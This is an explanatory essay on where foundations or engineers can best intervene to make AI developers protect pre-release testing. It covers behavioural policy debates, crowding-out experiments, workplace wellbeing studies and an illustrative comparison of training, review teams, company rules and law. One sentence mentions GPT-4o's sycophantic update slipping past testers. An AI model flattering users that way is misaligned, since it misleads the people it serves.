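Medical journal editors changed clinical trials within months because they controlled publication, which every researcher needed. Most people who want AI developers to behave more safely have much less control. A small foundation may be able to fund only one project, and an engineer may influence only a few colleagues, so they need to work out where a limited effort could change a decision.

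### Finding what is missing

Choosing a level starts with identifying the unsafe choice and the person who can make it. That person is often not the one who knows most about the danger. For example, a tester usually knows when a company has cut a test short, but someone else set the launch date.

That person may lack knowledge, time, authority or incentive. We can find out which by considering what they would do if someone clearly explained the danger to them. If they would then act safely, they lacked knowledge. If they would agree but have no hours for the work, they lack time. If they would try but a manager would overrule them, they lack authority. If they understand the danger and have the time and power to prevent it, but would still go ahead, they lack an incentive. What people did in the last such case is a better guide than what they say they would do, as shown by the freelancers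 who misdescribed their password habits.

| What is missing | What could supply it | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Training, or a specific request to the person | People pass the quiz, but the same faults reach release |
| Time | More staff or a longer schedule for the team | Testers still get the final model days before launch |
| Authority | A review team or board committee that can delay a launch | Managers overrule the reviewers, or the reviewers never object |
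| Incentive | A law, or a condition that large customers set together | Companies soften their promises, and nobody pays a penalty |

A safety problem often has more than one cause. Some testers sensed the fault in GPT-4o's sycophantic update but didn't have the authority to act on it. The people in charge also had no test that would detect it. Training the testers to notice more would not have solved either problem.

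Before an intervention begins, it helps to write down what would show that it has failed and when to check. Otherwise, the people running a training course, for example, may be tempted to judge it by attendance rather than by whether developers behave differently.

### Changing people or changing the rules

Chater and Loewenstein (2023, *Where next for behavioral public policy?*) think that behavioural scientists have too often chosen the wrong level. The two spent about two decades looking for ways to help people save more, lose weight and live more sustainably, but some of their interventions did not work and others had tiny effects compared with the problem. In 2022 they argued that their field had concentrated on trying to change what individuals do under the existing rules (the "i-frame") and neglected changing the rules themselves (the "s-frame").

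They also argued that companies encourage this focus on individuals to avoid regulation. In Bittel's *Why Climate Change and the Obesity Epidemic Are Not Your Fault*, Loewenstein gives the example of the personal carbon footprint, which the oil company BP promoted. People who blame their own habits for climate change may put less pressure on governments to regulate oil.

The right level depends largely on why the problem persists. If everyone involved wants to solve it but nobody knows how, research and education should help. If some of them profit from it, they will resist, and better information will change little. Experts agreed fairly early that taxes and bans would reduce smoking, but tobacco companies fought both the measures and the science.

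AI companies have problems of both kinds. Nobody knows how to rule out some of the dangers of a new model, and more research could help with that. Rushed testing is mostly a conflict between safety and a launch date, because companies already know that a week allows less testing than a month.

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar and former White House official, replies in *The real world of policymaking* (Sunstein, 2023) that governments already use behavioural science mostly to reform systems. For example, US officials justified fuel economy standards for carmakers partly with evidence that buyers misjudge fuel costs. He calls Chater and Loewenstein's account of corporate influence a conspiracy theory and says it neglects trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. The point about disagreement applies to AI, since people who agree that tests are too short may still disagree about how long they should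 be.

Hallsworth (2023), in *Behavioral public policy in practice*, calls the distinction between the two frames "incoherent, unhelpful". Chater and Loewenstein answer that it is clear once you say whose behaviour you mean. A ban on displaying cigarettes in shops changes the rules for shopkeepers but only nudges smokers, who can still buy them. Similarly, a company's testing policy changes the rules for its staff but not the rules under which the company competes.

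Chater and Loewenstein accept that the two approaches can work together, but they worry that policymakers will treat the milder one as a replacement for the stronger one.

### When a mild measure weakens support for a strong one

Researchers call this effect crowding out. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein tested for it in 2019 by asking people to imagine that they were policymakers. When the only option was a carbon tax, 70% of participants adopted it. Another group could also enrol households automatically in green electricity plans, with a right to opt out. In this group, 55% adopted the tax, although participants could choose both policies.

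An unrelated measure on retirement savings did not reduce support for the tax, so people were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. Training in public policy did not prevent the effect. Among graduates of a policy school, 76% supported the tax if they considered it first, compared with 59% if they considered the green electricity plan first. In the last experiment, the effect disappeared when the researchers told people how little the plan would achieve.

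Later research is divided. *Costly Distractions* (Hagmann, Liao and colleagues) proposes that individual and systemic measures compete for people's limited attention. But *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions* (Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues, 2025) found no crowding out in two experiments with more than 1,200 people in Iran and Australia. In the second experiment, support for government action did not differ between participants who rated only individual measures and those who rated only systemic ones.

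Beliefs about what works may explain part of the disagreement. Ghasemi and colleagues' participants thought systemic measures worked better, whereas participants in the 2019 experiments mostly rated the green electricity plan at least as effective as the tax. People are less likely to accept a weak substitute if they know it is weak. Beliefs can't be the whole explanation, because even people in the 2019 experiments who thought the tax was more effective became less willing to adopt it.

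These experiments measured opinions about policies, not what governments did. Sunstein, who worked on well over 2,000 regulations, knows of no case in which a measure aimed at individuals stopped a stronger one. Chater and Loewenstein say that other senior policymakers have told them of such cases. Sunstein's experience is some evidence, but an official could easily have missed cases in which nobody proposed a stronger measure because a milder one seemed to be enough.

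In AI safety, crowding out seems most likely when a company offers a course or a pledge while its board or a legislature is considering a binding rule on the same problem. The 2019 result suggests that organisers could easily reduce this risk by saying publicly how little the course will do about launch deadlines.

### What wellbeing programmes did for workers

Employers with stressed staff face a similar choice between teaching people to cope and changing workloads and schedules. Fleming's *Employee well-being outcomes from individual-level mental health interventions* used a survey of 46,336 workers in 233 UK organisations and found that people who took part in programmes such as mindfulness, resilience training and wellbeing apps were no better off than people who did not.

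The survey compared people at a single point in time, so it could have missed a benefit if stressed workers were more likely to sign up for courses. *Estimating effects of individual-level workplace mental wellbeing interventions* (Fleming, 2023), an earlier analysis of 27,919 workers, tried to allow for this selection effect by matching participants with similar colleagues in the same organisation and by separating people according to whether work stress had made them unwell in the past year. It still found no clear benefit from most programmes. Only volunteering had a positive result, which may be because happier people volunteer more.

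In *“More ambition” needed to improve workplace wellbeing, research suggests* (2024), Oxford's Wellbeing Research Centre says that changes to scheduling, management, staffing or job design are likely to do more for workers. That is plausible, but Fleming did not compare organisations that had made such changes with those that had not. Ballard (2024), the editor of a journal on occupational health, contrasts Fleming's study with a Harvard review of 83 studies, which found that changes to organisations and groups did help workers. Because the two used different methods, comparing them cannot show how much better the organisational changes are.

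Fleming also points out that such programmes reach few people. In a widely cited trial of a mindfulness app at two organisations, participants benefited, but only about 13% of workers took part. Even a course that works for everyone who takes it may therefore do little for the organisation.

### Four ways to protect testing time

Suppose a small foundation wants to stop frontier developers from cutting pre-release tests short, and can afford one project. It could pay for a course that teaches one developer's staff why short tests are dangerous. It could try to persuade that developer to give a review team the power to delay launches, or to adopt a rule that sets a minimum testing period. Or it could campaign for a law that sets the same minimum for every large developer.

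A rough way to compare these projects is to multiply together the chance that the company or legislature adopts the measure, the chance that people obey it when a launch date is close, and the share of all major releases it covers. The product is the share of major releases the foundation can expect to protect. For training, obeying the measure means that a team keeps its full testing time because of the course.

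All the figures in the table are assumptions for illustration, not estimates from data. They also assume that the four projects cost the same.

| Project | Adopted | Obeyed under launch pressure | Releases covered | Releases protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 80% | 2% | 25% | 0.4% |
| Review team with power to delay | 20% | 60% | 25% | 3.0% |
| Company rule | 40% | 25% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Law | 5% | 40% | 75% | 1.5% |

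Training has the best chance of adoption because it requires little from the company, but most people who take the course do not set the launch date. The company rule is easier to get adopted than the review team, but managers can also waive it more easily. The 40% figure for the law is close to the share of clinical trials reported on time under the US reporting law.

On these assumptions the review team comes first, but a slightly higher chance of passing the law would reverse the ranking. At 10% instead of 5%, the law ties with the review team, and at 15% it protects 4.5% of releases and is well ahead. Nobody can reliably tell a 5% chance from a 10% chance in politics, and a serious accident could raise the chance far above 10%. The law would also do better over a longer period, because a company can disband a review team more easily than a legislature can repeal a statute.

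The review team's advantage over the company rule also depends on how often people obey the team. If they obey it 45% of the time instead of 60%, it protects fewer releases than the rule does.

California's SB 53 could make the company rule more effective, because it requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. If the developer put its minimum testing time in its framework, and this raised compliance from 25% to 40%, the rule would protect 4% of releases and rank first. But the developer might be less willing to adopt the rule if breaking it could lead to a fine. If the chance of adoption fell from 40% to below 30%, the review team would again protect more releases than the rule.

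Training still ranks last after each of these changes. To match the review team, training would need a 15% chance of protecting a test, more than seven times the assumed figure.

The foundation may also care about the risk of achieving nothing, which is 95% for the law even before accounting for noncompliance. A donor who supports dozens of such projects can mostly ignore this risk, but a foundation with money for only one may not want to.

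If the foundation chooses the review team, it should track how many days testers have with the final version of each model. If that number has not risen after two or three major releases, or managers keep overruling the team, the project is failing and the foundation should consider intervening at a different level.

### What each level needs from the others

The four projects depend on each other. A law that sets a minimum number of testing days achieves little if the company fills them with easy tests. Regulators therefore need reviewers who can recognise a weak test, and most people with that skill learned it at AI companies or at outside evaluators such as METR. Without such reviewers, companies that run weak tests could still report compliance figures as near-perfect as those Ontario's hospitals reported for their surgical checklists.

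Reviewers in turn need protection, or they may leave, like the ethics worker who expected to have to cancel a launch. SB 53's whistleblower protections do not stop a manager from overruling reviewers about a launch date. Reviewers need a company rule against that, and executives or directors who will uphold it.

These connections can make training much more valuable. Suppose the developer already has a review team, and better-trained reviewers would raise the chance that people obey it from 60% to 70%. With the same 80% chance of adoption and 25% coverage, the training would protect an extra 2% of releases. That is five times as many as training alone protects, and more than the law protects under the original assumptions.

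### When to work on individuals

Training is a good use of money in that case because the reviewers already have authority and lack only skill. Acting on individuals also makes sense when someone makes an unsafe choice through neglect rather than under pressure, as in the password experiments.

Persuading one person at the top of a company can change what everyone else there does. Someone the chief executive trusts may therefore achieve more in a few conversations than a public campaign would, although the effect may not last.

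Some people can influence only the individuals and team they work with. A junior engineer can't pass a law or create a review team, but can teach three colleagues to run a test properly and ask a manager to put the testing schedule in writing.

Work with individuals can also show what a rule should require. Research found that far more employees saved for retirement when their employer enrolled them automatically, and in December 2022 the US Congress made automatic enrolment compulsory for many employers. A minimum testing time for AI models would need similar research, because it is unclear how many days a red team needs with a new model. A foundation could pay experienced testers to record when they find each serious fault, then work out how many they would have missed if testing had ended a week earlier. A company or a legislature could use those records to choose the minimum.
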